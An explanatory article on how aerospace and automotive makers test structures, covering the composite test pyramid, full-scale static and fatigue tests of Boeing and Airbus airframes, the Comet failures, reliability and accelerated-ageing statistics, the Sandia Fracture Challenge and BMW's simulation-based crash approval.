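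The 787 needed far more tests. Boeing's *787 Quality Information* reports more than 100,000 smaller-scale tests, while *Public-private partnership works to make certification of composite structures less costly* (Warwick, 2017) reports that certification required tens of thousands. The larger figure may include tests Boeing ran for its own purposes.

In a bolted joint, the bolt presses against one side of its hole. The composite there may crush, the bolt may tear out towards the edge, or its head may pull through the sheet. The bolt also tilts under load, an effect that engineers could not calculate when MIL-HDBK-3F was published. They therefore test realistic joints, including some with misaligned holes or gaps in the glue, in cold, normal and hot-wet conditions.

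Tests of details such as ribs with cut-outs show how stress builds up around an opening. A dropped tool tends to be most dangerous at the edge of such an opening or directly over a stiffener, so tests on plain sheets can overstate how well a structure tolerates damage.

A skin panel with stiffeners can also fail when the skin separates from the stiffeners. When a wing bends upwards, its upper skin is compressed and may buckle into waves between the stiffeners. The panel can still carry load, but the waves pull the skin away from the stiffeners. Resin, which is much weaker than the fibres, provides most of the resistance to this pull. Kootte (2023) studied this separation in a doctoral thesis, using coupons, single-stiffener specimens and whole panels.

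The wing box is the long hollow beam, made of skins, spars and ribs, that carries the wing's main loads. It both bends and twists, and its parts exert forces on each other that can pull their layers apart. According to MIL-HDBK-3F, these forces are among the hardest to design for because they arise unnoticed in large assemblies and analysts often treat them as minor in their models. With the complete airframe, engineers can also check how the load passes from the wings into the fuselage.

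### Predicting the next test

Engineers use the results from one level of testing to calculate what should happen at the next. They fit a model to the coupon results, predict how an element will break, and then test one to failure. If the result disagrees with the prediction, they look for a mistake in the model, the design or the test itself, and sometimes repeat tests at the level below. Once the two agree, they use the model to predict the behaviour of a larger specimen.

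At each level they also calculate a margin of safety:

margin = allowable / calculated stress − 1

The earlier coupon example gave a B-basis value of 547 MPa. If the model predicts a stress of 500 MPa in a wing panel at the highest load the panel must carry, the margin is 547 / 500 − 1, or about 9 per cent. If strain gauges on a test panel then show that the real stress is 12 per cent higher, at 560 MPa, the margin falls to −2 per cent. The engineers have to thicken the panel, although the coupon results were correct.

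The method worked well for the 777 tail. Before building the production box for the horizontal stabiliser, Boeing tested a nearly identical one, loading it through two simulated lifetimes, damaging it, repairing it and finally breaking it. The box failed above the required load, and the engineers had predicted the skin's failure using results from panels with five stiffeners.

Regulators have built their guidance around this method. The FAA's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (AC 20-107B, 2009) describes two ways to prove static strength. A company can rely on "analysis supported by test evidence" if tests of details, subcomponents and components show that its model predicts local strains adequately, and the validated model gives positive margins everywhere. Without enough such tests, the company has to load the component beyond the normal requirement to allow for variation in the material and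 process. The guidance is not mandatory, but a company that chooses another method has to persuade the FAA that the method is adequate.

The statistical basis for testing is much weaker above the coupon level. Engineers know how many coupons they need for a given confidence, but MIL-HDBK-3F describes the numbers of specimens at higher levels as "somewhat arbitrary" and based largely on experience, judgement and cost. Engineers assume that the strength and scatter measured in coupons carry over to larger structures, but *Reshaping the testing pyramid*, a University of Southampton research project, starts from the criticism that coupon results do not always carry over well. Testing two airframes can reveal a large mistake in that assumption but is not enough to establish what 99 per cent of airframes will withstand.

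### Limit load, ultimate load and the 787 wing

Limit load is the highest load an aircraft is expected to meet in service, and ultimate load is 1.5 times as high. For the 787 wing, limit load was roughly equivalent to 2.5 times the force of gravity, according to MIT Technology Review, so ultimate load was about 3.75 times. The FAA requires a structure to hold ultimate load for three seconds, FlightGlobal reported. A composite structure must do this even with damage that inspectors could barely see. With clearly visible damage, it must still carry limit load.

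In a full-scale static test, hydraulic jacks push and pull on the structure while strain gauges measure how much it stretches. Engineers compare the measurements with their model's predictions as the load rises. They can check much of the model at limit load without breaking anything, but they have to reach ultimate load to prove the required strength, and load the structure until it breaks to find out where it fails and how much strength it had beyond the requirement.

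On 15 November 2008, Boeing tested a 787 wing box to destruction. The box was about 15 metres long and reached from near the centre of the aircraft to about half the span of the wing, with composite skins and spars and aluminium ribs (Boeing, 2008). The crew raised the load in steps of 10 per cent to limit load and on to 130 per cent, then increased it steadily until the box broke, according to FlightGlobal. It broke above 150 per cent of limit load, at the location the engineers had expected. Boeing did not disclose the load at failure, so outsiders cannot tell how well the model predicted the box's strength.

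Passing this test did not guarantee that the rest of the wing was sound. Five months later, Boeing loaded the wing of a complete static-test airframe to its limit and afterwards found that composite layers had unexpectedly separated where the wing meets the body.

The complete wing reached ultimate load on 28 March 2010. The jacks bent the wings upwards by about 7.6 metres while the crew pressurised the fuselage to 150 per cent of its normal maximum. The test took just over two hours, and Boeing then analysed the data before confirming on 7 April that the airframe had met all the requirements. The 787 had first flown in December 2009, so a failure would have affected aircraft that were already flying.

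The full series of static tests ran from September 2008 to March 2010. Applying the load twice as fast would have saved an hour on the final test, so most of the time Boeing could have saved was in preparing the tests, analysing the results and fixing the problems they revealed.

A test of this kind covers few of the conditions an aircraft meets. Engineers can soak a wing with moisture and heat it before loading it, but this is difficult with such a large structure. They usually test at room temperature and correct for the difference using results from smaller specimens, at the lower levels of the pyramid. If a hot, wet panel keeps 85 per cent of its room-temperature strength, for example, a dry wing at room temperature would have to hold 150 / 0.85, or about 176 per cent of limit load, to show that a hot, wet wing could hold 150 per cent. Engineers can instead make the correction in their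 calculations and load the wing only to 150 per cent.

### Changing the material halfway up

A company that changes the resin, the supplier or how it cures the composite may have to test coupons again. The FAA guidance advises against changing an established production process without testing the differences, and requires further proof of strength after a major change to an approved structure. If the new coupons are weaker or fail differently, the company also has to reconsider the elements, panels and boxes it made the old way.

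Rousseau estimates that coupon testing takes at least nine months, or 18 to be more cautious, including making the panels, cutting them up and writing the reports. Moisture conditioning alone takes two months. But he says designers start work with estimated properties and expect the final values before they release the drawings. Early in a programme, coupon testing can therefore take a year or more without delaying the aircraft.

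A late change delays testing much more than an early one. Suppose coupon tests take 12 months, panel tests eight and wing-box tests ten, and each level starts halfway through the one below. The box tests then finish in month 20. Changing the resin in month 2 and starting again would push that to month 22, while the same change in month 18 would push it to month 38. Restarting every test is the worst case, because engineers repeat only the tests that the change could affect. They can also avoid some of the delay by trying out the production process at a realistic size before they begin the expensive tests.

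An AI system that proposed a slightly better resin every month would therefore not improve the wing every month. The company would have to keep one resin for the whole programme or repeat part of the test pyramid with each change.

### Attempts to remove the middle levels

Computer models could in principle replace some of the tests between coupons and airframes. Rousseau says that full-scale tests account for half the cost of certification testing, and detail and subcomponent tests for a third. Eliminating half of the detail and subcomponent tests would therefore save about a sixth of the total cost. It would save time only if those tests were on the critical path.

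His colleague Scott Norwood analysed several years of Lockheed's test programmes. CompositesWorld's *Aerocomposite material certification* reports his finding that coupon tests took the most time but cost the least, while airframe tests cost the most but could be done relatively quickly. He thought calculation could reduce the number of element, subcomponent and component tests, but considered coupon data too valuable to give up.

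Roger Assaker, president of the software company e-Xstream, wanted to start with the coupons. CompositesWorld (2017) printed his estimate for a completely new material:

| | Physical tests only | Mostly simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coupons | 31,104 | 2,592 |
| Cost | $5.7 million | $0.48 million |
| Duration (days) | 600 | 50 |

All three figures fall by a factor of 12, so the estimate treats time as proportional to the number of coupons. The resulting 50 days is too short if the remaining coupons need two months of moisture conditioning. Assaker's answer is to calculate wet strength from dry tests, but then the time saved depends on how accurate that calculation is. Rousseau also objected that no one would test the 48 layups assumed in the estimate. With his figure of 12 layups, physical testing would need 7,776 coupons. Assaker and Rousseau eventually agreed that simulation is useful for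 deciding which physical tests to run.

NASA launched a larger attempt, the Advanced Composites Project, in 2013. It aimed to cut design cycle time and testing by 30 per cent by developing better ways of predicting strength and life. Companies including Boeing and Lockheed Martin joined, but Warwick reports that disputes over intellectual property had to be settled first, and that the consortium began "real work" on its second phase only in early 2017. That phase was due to end in September 2019.

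The project concentrated on progressive damage analysis, in which a finite element model follows cracks and separating layers as they spread. *Test/Analysis Correlation of Damage States in Post-buckled Stiffened Validation Building Block Specimens* (Leone, Davila and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers applied several such methods to increasingly large specimens, working towards buckled panels with several stiffeners. These panels are a suitable problem because they belong to the middle of the pyramid, but the researchers still had to run physical tests at several sizes to find out whether the models worked.

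NASA's *Five Year Study of Advanced Composites Enters Final Review* describes cooperation among roughly 50 organisations and a range of new methods, but gives no measured reduction in development time. The 30 per cent reduction is therefore still a target. Meeting it would shorten the 30-month programme in the earlier example by 24 per cent, because the saving applies only to its 24 months of prototype cycles.

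The models were particularly weak on fatigue, the gradual growth of damage under repeated loads. Clay's *How ready are progressive damage analysis tools?* reported on an evaluation, overseen by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, that cast doubt on whether such models could replace fatigue tests.

Airbus has taken a less ambitious approach by reusing old tests. *Smart(er) testing* (van Doeselaar, Rabois and Leon-Dufour, 2015) describes a vertical tail whose strains, repeated loads and likely damage all fell within the range of earlier programmes, so Airbus concluded that it did not need to repeat the fatigue part of the test. The A350 went beyond Airbus's earlier experience, so the company built large demonstrators, including a fuselage barrel and an outer wing box, to check the models before relying on them for the final design.

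### The advantage of familiar materials

The pyramid's defenders argue that it exposes mistakes while they are cheap to fix. Complete airframes are available only late in a programme, when finding out that a material is unsuitable could be disastrous for the company. Rousseau puts coupon testing at about $500,000 per material and calls it "cheap insurance". CompositesWorld's *Statistical data pooling in design allowables* puts the norm higher, at $1.5 million and 24 months, but even that is small compared with the cost of redesigning a wing.

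Critics reply that the testing makes it too hard to introduce new materials. The cost of coupon tests is probably not the only reason. A company that chooses a new material also loses the benefit of its earlier tests at every higher level. European rules allow a company to rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for similar structures. After the 777, Boeing planned to skip the pre-production tail box on its next programme unless the materials or configuration changed significantly. Norwood likewise found that composites needed more testing than other materials mainly because engineers had less existing data for them.

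Simulation does not remove this advantage, since engineers first have to validate a damage model on similar structures. A company with decades of results for one carbon-fibre prepreg can probably use a model to skip many tests of a new panel made from it. For an unfamiliar material, the company would need to do much of the testing before it could trust the model.

The trade-off is different for small products. A company that makes bicycle frames can afford to break many complete frames and may need to test fewer coupons and elements, according to CompositesWorld's *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 2*. A robot arm is closer to a bicycle frame than to a wing. Its maker could test new materials directly in finished arms, and would need many levels of smaller tests only if the arms were expensive to break or their failure would be dangerous.

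## Tests that need a long time or many units

Loading a robot arm until it breaks shows how much it can lift once, but the arm may still crack from fatigue after a million lighter lifts. Other kinds of damage build up slowly too. Hot metal under a steady load gradually stretches, which engineers call creep. Salt and moisture corrode metal, moving parts wear, and batteries lose capacity. Manufacturers need to know how fast this damage builds up to say how long a product will last, and so far they have mostly had to wait to find out.

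### Why slow damage is hard to compute

Fatigue cracks usually start at something much smaller than an element of a structural model, such as a scratch or the edge of a rivet hole. The number of load cycles a part survives also depends very steeply on the stress at that spot. A common approximation for metals is

N = C / S^m

where N is the number of cycles to failure, S the size of the repeated stress, and C and m constants that engineers fit to test results. Suppose m is 5 and the real stress is 10 per cent higher than the model predicts. The predicted life is then 1.1^5, or about 1.6, times the real one. A stress error that hardly matters for a single load can therefore ruin a prediction of fatigue life.

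Other kinds of damage are no easier to predict. Corrosion depends on where water collects and where the paint is chipped, and wear changes the surfaces as they rub. A battery that loses 20 per cent of its capacity over 2,000 charges loses an average of 0.01 per cent per charge, largely to unwanted side reactions. To calculate its life from chemistry alone, engineers would have to predict the rate of those losses accurately, and how it changes as the battery ages. Instead, they fit formulas to the results of long tests, and have to repeat at least some of the tests when the material changes.

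Free labour would not shorten these tests much, because a machine does nearly all the work. Element, a commercial testing laboratory, says composite coupons often run at 5 to 10 load cycles per second to keep them from heating up. At 10 per second, ten million cycles take almost 12 days. Finding the fatigue strength of one type of bolt or screw takes many such runs at different loads. According to *Accelerated Small Specimen Test Method for Measuring the Fatigue Strength* (2000), the classical method often takes three months to four years, even with several machines.

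### Full-scale fatigue tests

Aircraft makers also test a complete airframe for fatigue. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) describes a rig that bends the wings and pressurises the fuselage to reproduce each flight from taxiing out to taxiing in. Most of the simulated flights are short hops in calm weather, but a few are long and rough, with thunderstorms over mountains. The rig averages about 160 flights a day and had passed 63,000 by July 2026. Boeing plans 120,000, which is more than three lifetimes. At that rate, the full test would take just over two years.

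The 787 test lasted from August 2010 to September 2015. Boeing simulated 165,000 flights, 3.75 times the design life of 44,000. A 787 in service makes about 600 flights a year, so the test simulated 275 years of flying in five years. FlightGlobal had reported a plan to do it in three. According to *Dreamliners don't crack* (James, 2015), the test also started 18 months late because of the flaw where the wing meets the body. Boeing says it found no fatigue in the composite airframe, but that statement doesn't cover the metal parts, and Boeing published it while defending the 787 against claims about its structure.

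The German testing company IABG planned to put an A380 airframe through 47,500 simulated flights, 2.5 times the design target of 19,000. It expected the test to take 26 months. The rig would run day and night for 380 days of that time, at 125 flights a day, and inspections and other stops would take up the rest. A rig that ran twice as fast would have saved 190 days, cutting the plan to about 20 months. To save much more, IABG would also have had to inspect the airframe faster.

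Rigs have not obviously become faster, either. In the 1990s, the original 777's rig simulated about 250 flights a day. Each took roughly four minutes and represented what Boeing (1997) describes as a 90-minute short-haul mission. The 777-9 rig simulates about two-thirds as many flights a day. The comparison is imperfect because the 777-9's wings are larger and its simulated flights may be more complicated. But hydraulic jacks have to move a real wing up and down, and better computers do little to speed that up.

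These tests delay a new airliner less than their length suggests, because airlines can start flying it before the test ends. The A380 needed only 5,000 simulated flights for certification, according to IABG. At the planned rate, that is 40 days of testing. The test then has to stay ahead of the fleet. Aviation Week's *Airbus completes fatigue testing on A400M as it heads toward certification* reports that Airbus had to keep the simulated flights for the A400M, a military transport, at least a year ahead of real operations. If a crack appears in the third year of testing, though, the manufacturer may have to repair every aircraft it has delivered.

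### The Comet's test section

A long fatigue test can still give the wrong answer. The British manufacturer de Havilland built the Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. The company was aiming for about 10,000 flights. In 1953 it tested the front part of a cabin, which lasted for 18,000 pressurisations before a crack at the corner of a window ended the test. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, after 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

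Investigators then put a complete Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights. The aircraft failed after 3,060 flights, 1,230 real and 1,830 simulated. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) had to explain why de Havilland's specimen had lasted six times as long.

The most likely explanation is that de Havilland had used the same specimen for its strength tests and raised the pressure to as much as twice the normal level. Strain gauges on the tank specimen later implied a stress of about 300 MPa at the edge of a window at normal pressure. Doubling this gives 600 MPa, but the alloy breaks at about 450 MPa, so the metal at the corners must have stretched permanently instead. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched corners.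 Each later pressurisation had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull the corners apart, so cracks took longer to form. The Comets that carried passengers lacked this protection because they had never been pressurised to twice the normal level.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry he had known that an overload might lengthen the specimen's life. He thought 18,000 cycles was more than enough to allow for this, and the inquiry found his view reasonable given what engineers knew at the time.

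The overload may not explain the whole difference. De Havilland had closed the open end of its test section with a stiff bulkhead, close enough to the windows to change the stress around them. Fatigue lives also vary widely. The inquiry cited experience that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress differ by at least 9 to 1. The lives in the two crashes and the tank test fall within a range of 3.4 to 1, which scatter can easily explain. De Havilland's specimen lasted 20 times as long as the Comet that broke up after 900 flights, a difference that is harder to explain by scatter alone. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the specimen's long life largely to the overload. It also quotes a 1956 British rule that requires a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests.

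Leaving out loads can also mislead engineers. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, describe a test on another Comet that applied cabin pressure but no wing loads. The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles, and cracks grew about a quarter as fast as in the earlier tank test. They conclude that the usual simplifications are likely to make an aircraft last longer in a test than in service. About 90 per cent of the life was gone by the time a crack was 6 mm long, so stopping a test early to look for cracks would have shown very little.

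### Showing reliability with many units

Some failures have little to do with age. An electronic component may be about as likely to fail in its second year as in its first. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours of operation is

P = e^(−T/θ)

where θ is the mean time between failures. To claim a given θ with 95 per cent confidence after a test without failures, a company needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

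T ≥ −ln(0.05) × θ ≈ 3 × θ

As with the 29 coupons, the test would probably have produced a failure if the product were worse than claimed.

T is the total test time across all units. Suppose a company wants to show that its robot runs for 50,000 hours between failures. The test needs 150,000 hours without a failure, which would take one robot 17 years. With 1,000 robots, it takes 150 hours, or just over six days. If one robot fails during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × θ, and the test takes about ten days.

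However, the six-day test can't detect problems that develop later. If every robot has a bearing that wears out after 8,000 hours, all 1,000 robots will pass the test and then stop working within a year of continuous use. The formula assumes that old robots are as reliable as new ones, and testing more new robots for six days can't verify that.

Extra units do help a little with wear, if engineers already know how it behaves. In the Weibull distribution, a standard formula for lifetimes, the strength of the evidence from a test without failures depends on

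n × t^β

where n is the number of units, t the time each one runs, and β a measure of how sharply failures increase with age. For random failures β is 1, so 1,000 units cut the time by a factor of 1,000. If β is 4, a plausible value for wear, they cut it by a factor of only 1,000^(1/4), or 5.6. The same formula helps explain why aircraft makers run one airframe for several lifetimes. With β at 4, one airframe tested for two lifetimes provides as much evidence as 16 airframes tested for one.

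Even with many units, testing is impractical for measuring the rates of very rare failures. Aviation authorities generally expect a catastrophic system failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours, or 342 years with 1,000 units. Companies have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts instead, and the calculation can be badly wrong, as Boeing learned when two 787 batteries failed in January 2013.

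### Accelerated ageing

Many kinds of ageing are chemical reactions, and these speed up with heat. Engineers can therefore age a product faster in an oven and use the Arrhenius formula to estimate how much faster:

AF = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

AF is the acceleration factor. E is the activation energy, the energy barrier the reaction has to overcome, in electronvolts (eV). k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 eV per kelvin, and the two temperatures are in kelvins.

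A component with an activation energy of 0.7 eV ages about 96 times as fast in an oven at 85°C (358 K) as it does at its normal operating temperature of 25°C (298 K). At that rate, about 38 days in the oven produce the same aging as ten years of use.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the factor is only 26, and the 38 days represent 2.7 years of use. Engineers measure the activation energy by running the test at several temperatures and comparing the rates. The coolest runs are the most informative about normal use, but they take the longest.

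The formula fails when heat starts a different kind of damage. A plastic seal that would never leak at 25°C may soften and leak at 85°C, and the company may then spend months fixing a problem that no customer would have had. A hot test can also miss a real failure, which is more dangerous. Fast charging a lithium-ion battery in the cold can deposit metallic lithium on an electrode. Heat makes this less likely, so a battery that does well in the oven may fail in its first winter.

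Raising the load has similar problems. By the earlier formula, 20 per cent more stress should shorten a fatigue test by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5. But a high enough load can stretch the metal permanently and protect it from fatigue, as it probably did in the Comet. Kobayashi and Terada's *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* gives an example in which occasional overloads made a specimen last four times as long.

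### Tests that stay slow

Whether a company can shorten a test depends on what it wants to learn:

| Question | Effect of testing 1,000 units | Effect of harsher conditions |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a component fail at random? | About 1,000 times faster | Often faster still |
| How quickly does a known chemical reaction age a component? | Little faster, but shows how much units differ | Up to about 100 times faster in the oven example |
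| How do fatigue, corrosion and wear together age a machine? | Little faster | Unreliable, because each responds differently |

Airframes are an example of the last row. A second rig would show how much two airframes differ, but neither would reach its 120,000th flight any sooner. Running the flights faster also changes the mix of damage. The 787 on the rig went through 275 years' worth of flights but had only five years to corrode. Airlines therefore have to keep inspecting old aircraft for damage the rig had no time to produce.

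Since a company can run its tests side by side, the slowest one determines the total time. If a reliability test takes six days, an oven test 38 and a fatigue test 750, using robots to build a thousand extra test units will hardly shorten the 750 days. The company can start selling before the slowest test ends, as aircraft makers do, and accept the risk of having to repair units it has sold. It can also design for a shorter life, since a factory that replaces its robots with better ones every two years doesn't need to know how they would have worked in their tenth year.

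## Deciding when a simulation may replace a test

Manufacturers would most like to replace fatigue tests that run for years and crash tests that destroy a prototype. Engineers judge whether a model is good enough for one stated purpose, because the accuracy it needs depends on how they will use the result. A crash model may be accurate enough to reliably show which of two rails is better but too inaccurate to show that a car meets a legal limit.

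### From the decision to the last physical check

Engineers begin by writing down which test they want to skip, what it measures and what limit the measurement has to meet. This takes a few meetings, but without it they may validate the model against the wrong measurement. A model can match a car's deceleration in a crash well and still predict poorly how far the firewall moves.

The kind of accuracy a simulation needs also depends on the decision. Checking a design against a fixed limit is much more demanding than comparing designs. Suppose a model understates the firewall's movement by 10 mm in every design. It still ranks the designs correctly, but if the limit is 100 mm, it will pass a car that really reaches 105 mm. Frank Bauer, who heads virtual crash safety at BMW Group, says the company's simulations have gone from a rough tool for comparisons to a reliable source of absolute figures.

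The next step is verification, in which engineers run the program on problems with known answers, then refine the mesh to see whether the result changes. The software company does much of the checking against known answers. Refining the mesh makes each crash simulation take much longer, so engineers may do it for one part rather than the whole car. If they skip verification, two errors can cancel. A coarse mesh tends to make a structure too stiff, and an engineer may unknowingly compensate by entering weld strengths that are too low. The simulation then matches the test, but it may be wrong for the next car, which has different welds.

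Validation is usually the most expensive step because it needs physical tests. The tests should be close to the intended use, with the same materials, joints, speeds and types of failure. BMW's B-pillar tests were close to the intended use in how the steel cracked, but not in speed. A company that skips validation can make the same mistake in every simulation without noticing.

Engineers then estimate how far off the next prediction could be. One way is to take the errors from earlier tests and treat them like coupon strengths:

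predicted value + average error + k × s ≤ limit

The average error is the average amount by which the test results exceeded the predictions, s is the standard deviation of the errors, and k is the same tolerance factor as for a B-basis strength. Suppose a model predicts 80 mm of movement against a limit of 100 mm, and its past errors average zero with a standard deviation of 6 mm. With five earlier tests, k is 3.408 and the left side comes to 100.4 mm, just over the limit. With ten tests it falls to 94.1 mm, and with 30 to 90.7 mm. The company therefore has good grounds for skipping the crash test if it has ten or 30 earlier tests, but not if it has only five. If the prediction were 90 mm, the left side would be 100.7 mm even with 30 tests, so the company would still need to run the crash test.

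This calculation takes little work once the tests have been done. Without it, engineers have a single number and can't tell whether the margin is large enough. The calculation also assumes that the new car resembles the earlier ones, so engineers have to define the range in which the model holds, such as certain steels, welded joints and impact speeds up to 60 km/h. Writing the range down takes little effort, but every extension needs more tests. If nobody writes it down, someone will eventually use the model outside that range, for example on a glued aluminium body.

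Finally, the company keeps at least one physical check, preferably where the model is least certain, because otherwise customers may be the first to discover an error. For the Gran Coupé, BMW crash-tested early cars made with the production tools. The check uses a prototype or two, and if the result differs from the prediction, the company may have to run the tests it had hoped to skip.

### The Sandia Fracture Challenge

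Engineers rarely publish predictions made before a test, so it is hard to know how often their models would have been right. To investigate this for tearing metal, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, invited engineers in May 2012 to predict how a small steel plate would break when a machine pulled it apart. The plate was about 3 mm thick, with a slot in one side and three holes near the end of the slot. Participants had four months to predict the path of the crack, the force on the plate when each crack began, and how far the slot would have opened by then.

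Sandia gave the teams measurements from the same sheet of steel as the challenge specimen, including tension tests and tests on specimens that already had a crack. It tested the challenge specimen only after issuing the challenge, so nobody could know the result beforehand. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues explain in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* that the aim was to assess the whole process of making a prediction with the limited data and time that engineers have in practice.

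Thirteen teams took part:

| Quantity | Teams within the experimental scatter |
|---|---|
| Force at the first crack | Nearly all |
| Slot opening at the first crack | A few |
| Force at the second crack | 7 |
| Slot opening at the second crack | 1 |

The good results for the first force are less impressive than they look, because the force hardly changed as the slot opened. A team could be badly wrong about when the crack would start and still get the force right. In the main laboratory, nine of the ten specimens cracked along the same path, and their slots had opened by 2.0 to 2.8 mm at the first crack. That is a good deal of variation, but the predictions varied much more. The two most successful teams used very different rules for when the steel fails, so the challenge did not show which rule was better.

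In physical tests across three laboratories, the crack went through two of the holes in 12 specimens and through only one in the other four. Every team had predicted one of these two paths. The paths probably differed because the workshop had drilled some holes slightly out of place, in most specimens by more than the permitted 0.05 mm. A team could therefore correctly predict how the plate would crack if made exactly as drawn, yet be wrong about most of the plates tested.

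No team checked whether a finer mesh would change its answer, and none varied the dimensions within their tolerances before submitting its prediction. One team used a mesh of 2 million elements, which left time for only a few runs to estimate its uncertainty. Others misread a question or copied down a wrong number. Such mistakes can cause larger errors than the physics modeling, but they tend not to appear in articles that engineers write after they know the result.

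Sandia repeated the exercise in 2014 with a titanium sheet. It pulled some specimens slowly and others fast enough to break in about 0.1 seconds, roughly the length of a car crash. The 14 teams received the specimens' measured dimensions and data from shear tests, and their predictions were generally closer than in the first exercise. Boyce and colleagues (2016) still found that teams were inconsistent in how they modeled the machine's grip on the specimen. Some predictions also suffered because fast deformation heats the metal, and the models needed to account for that heating.

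The third challenge, in 2016, used 3D-printed steel bars with internal cavities. Fourteen institutions submitted 21 predictions, and *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports that all of them identified where the crack would start and which way it would go. Two teams predicted a force-displacement curve that stayed within the experimental range. Predictions of stretching at particular points on the surface were less accurate.

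Kramer and colleagues think the models improved, particularly those of teams that had taken part before. That is plausible, but the teams also received more data each time, and all 19 of the printed bars cracked in the same way, so the crack path may have been easier to predict. The estimates of uncertainty improved less. Few teams considered the pores in the printed metal, although Sandia had supplied scans of them.

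### Why a blind prediction is better evidence

Like the composite failure theories, a fracture model with enough adjustable constants can match a known result even if it is a bad model. *Bayesian inversion for unified ductile phase-field fracture* (2021) describes a method that finds the material properties that best reproduce measurements on a Sandia specimen. This is a sensible way to estimate properties nobody can measure directly, but the resulting match is weak evidence that the model would predict how a different specimen fractures.

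Passing a blind test is stronger evidence that a model is good than fitting results after adjustment. Suppose a good model has a 90 per cent chance of landing within the experimental scatter in a blind test, and a bad one has a 20 per cent chance of doing so by luck. If an engineer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be good or bad, a blind success raises the probability that it is good to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. If the engineer instead adjusts the model until it fits, good and bad models both succeed nearly every time, so the probability stays close to 50 per cent.

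When many models enter a blind test, some bad ones may succeed by luck. If thirteen bad models each had a 20 per cent chance of success, two or three would succeed on average. A company that picks the winner of such a test should test it again on another problem before relying on it.

Adjusting a model after a blind prediction is still useful if the blind result stays on record. *Sandia Fracture Challenge*, by Pack, Luo and Wierzbicki, presents both a full calibration and the blind prediction that their MIT laboratory made from very limited material data. A company would want to use the fully calibrated model, and the model's next real test would be its first prediction for a new part.

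Some blind predictions of fracture have been very good. In a separate contest, the Damage Mechanics Challenge, teams predicted how a brittle specimen would break under combined bending and twisting. *Calibration and Validation of a Phase-Field Model of Brittle Fracture* (2024) reports a predicted peak force 2.5 per cent below the experimental average. The predicted displacement at peak force was about 13 per cent too large, but the model reproduced the crack's complicated twisting path. Another entry, *Damage Mechanics Challenge* (2024), predicted a peak force within the scatter of four repeated tests, after its modellers had checked how the mesh affected their results.

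Both entries used a phase-field model, which represents a crack as a narrow band of damaged material, so the user does not have to specify the crack's path in advance. They show that simulation can predict a complicated fracture before anyone has seen it. But teams with poor predictions may have been less willing to publish them, and brittle materials break with little of the permanent stretching that makes fracture in steel hard to predict.

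### BMW's hybrid type approval

In February 2026 BMW announced that the KBA, Germany's motor transport authority, had recognised its simulations as equivalent to certain physical crash tests for type approval. BMW says it is the first carmaker to replace some of these tests in Germany, and calls the combination of physical and virtual tests "hybrid homologation".

The KBA accepted the method only after TÜV SÜD, a technical inspection company, had audited it. BMW had been working on the method since 2024, though it has spent about twenty years developing the underlying models and validating them against crashes. Michael Klein, who heads the department responsible for safety approvals, says its experts re-examined the legal test procedures to find where they could use an equivalent method. A new carmaker might need far longer than two years to collect the same kind of validation evidence, even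 if it could copy the paperwork in that time.

BMW says it can replace "a whole series" of crash tests, but it doesn't name them or say how closely the simulations had to match physical results. The safest tests to replace would be repeats on variants of a car BMW has already crashed, though outsiders can't tell whether the recognition is limited to those. BMW reports savings in prototypes, time and money without giving figures. The time saving could be small if the approval tests used to run at the same time as longer tests of other parts of the car.

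European law allows virtual testing only for procedures that the regulations list, and it requires the manufacturer to validate its model against a physical test. Under KBA's *Annex to the certificate of designation* (2024), which sets out what one testing organisation may do, designation for virtual testing does not include the authority's agreement to the validation report. A qualified laboratory with good software therefore still has to convince the authority that the particular model is valid.

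This arrangement seems sensible, because an organisation can be competent at simulation in general but still have a poor model of one kind of crash. It also means a better program doesn't automatically reduce the number of approval tests. Someone has to validate the program, and if a test is not on the list, legislators may have to change the rules.

### Safety ratings with and without virtual tests

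Type approval sets a minimum standard, while rating organisations compare cars for buyers. The main European one, Euro NCAP, introduced a stricter scheme in 2026 that includes virtual tests. The manufacturer first shows that its model agrees with physical results, then simulates impacts or occupants that the physical tests don't cover. The simulations therefore mainly add cases, and the physical crash tests remain. Dnistran reports in *The BMW iX3 Just Aced Euro NCAP’s Newer, Stricter Safety Tests* that the iX3, one of the first two cars rated under the scheme, scored 86 per cent for crash protection, a category that includes frontal and side impacts.

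The virtual tests reduce an old weakness of crash ratings. A carmaker that knows the exact speed, barrier and dummy can tune its airbags to that one crash. If it also has to show good results for a smaller driver at a different speed, such tuning helps its rating less. Physically crashing a car for every combination would be too expensive.

By contrast, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars in the United States, expects its crash tests to remain physical even as carmakers use more simulation in design, according to Nash in *Virtual simulation won’t change full-scale crash tests, says IIHS*. There is little sign that its practice has changed. Agent009 reports in *2026 BMW i4 Has No Problems With IIHS Crash Testing* that the IIHS still crashed the 2026 i4, and marked down the rear seat slightly because the belt let the dummy move a little too far as it rebounded.

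Better models would weaken only some of the reasons for rating cars with physical crash tests. The manufacturer has the detailed model of its car and wants a good score, so an outside organisation would have to check much of the manufacturer's work. A simulation also normally represents the car as designed, while crashing a car from the production line can reveal bad factory welds that no improvement in the design model would show.

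### Certification by analysis

In aviation, certification by analysis means showing compliance with an airworthiness rule by calculation in place of some physical tests. For example, the US rule for airliner seats, 14 CFR 25.562, describes two crash conditions, one mainly forwards with a peak of at least 16 times the force of gravity and one mainly downwards with at least 14. The manufacturer can test the seat on a sled under both conditions, or it can use "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat".

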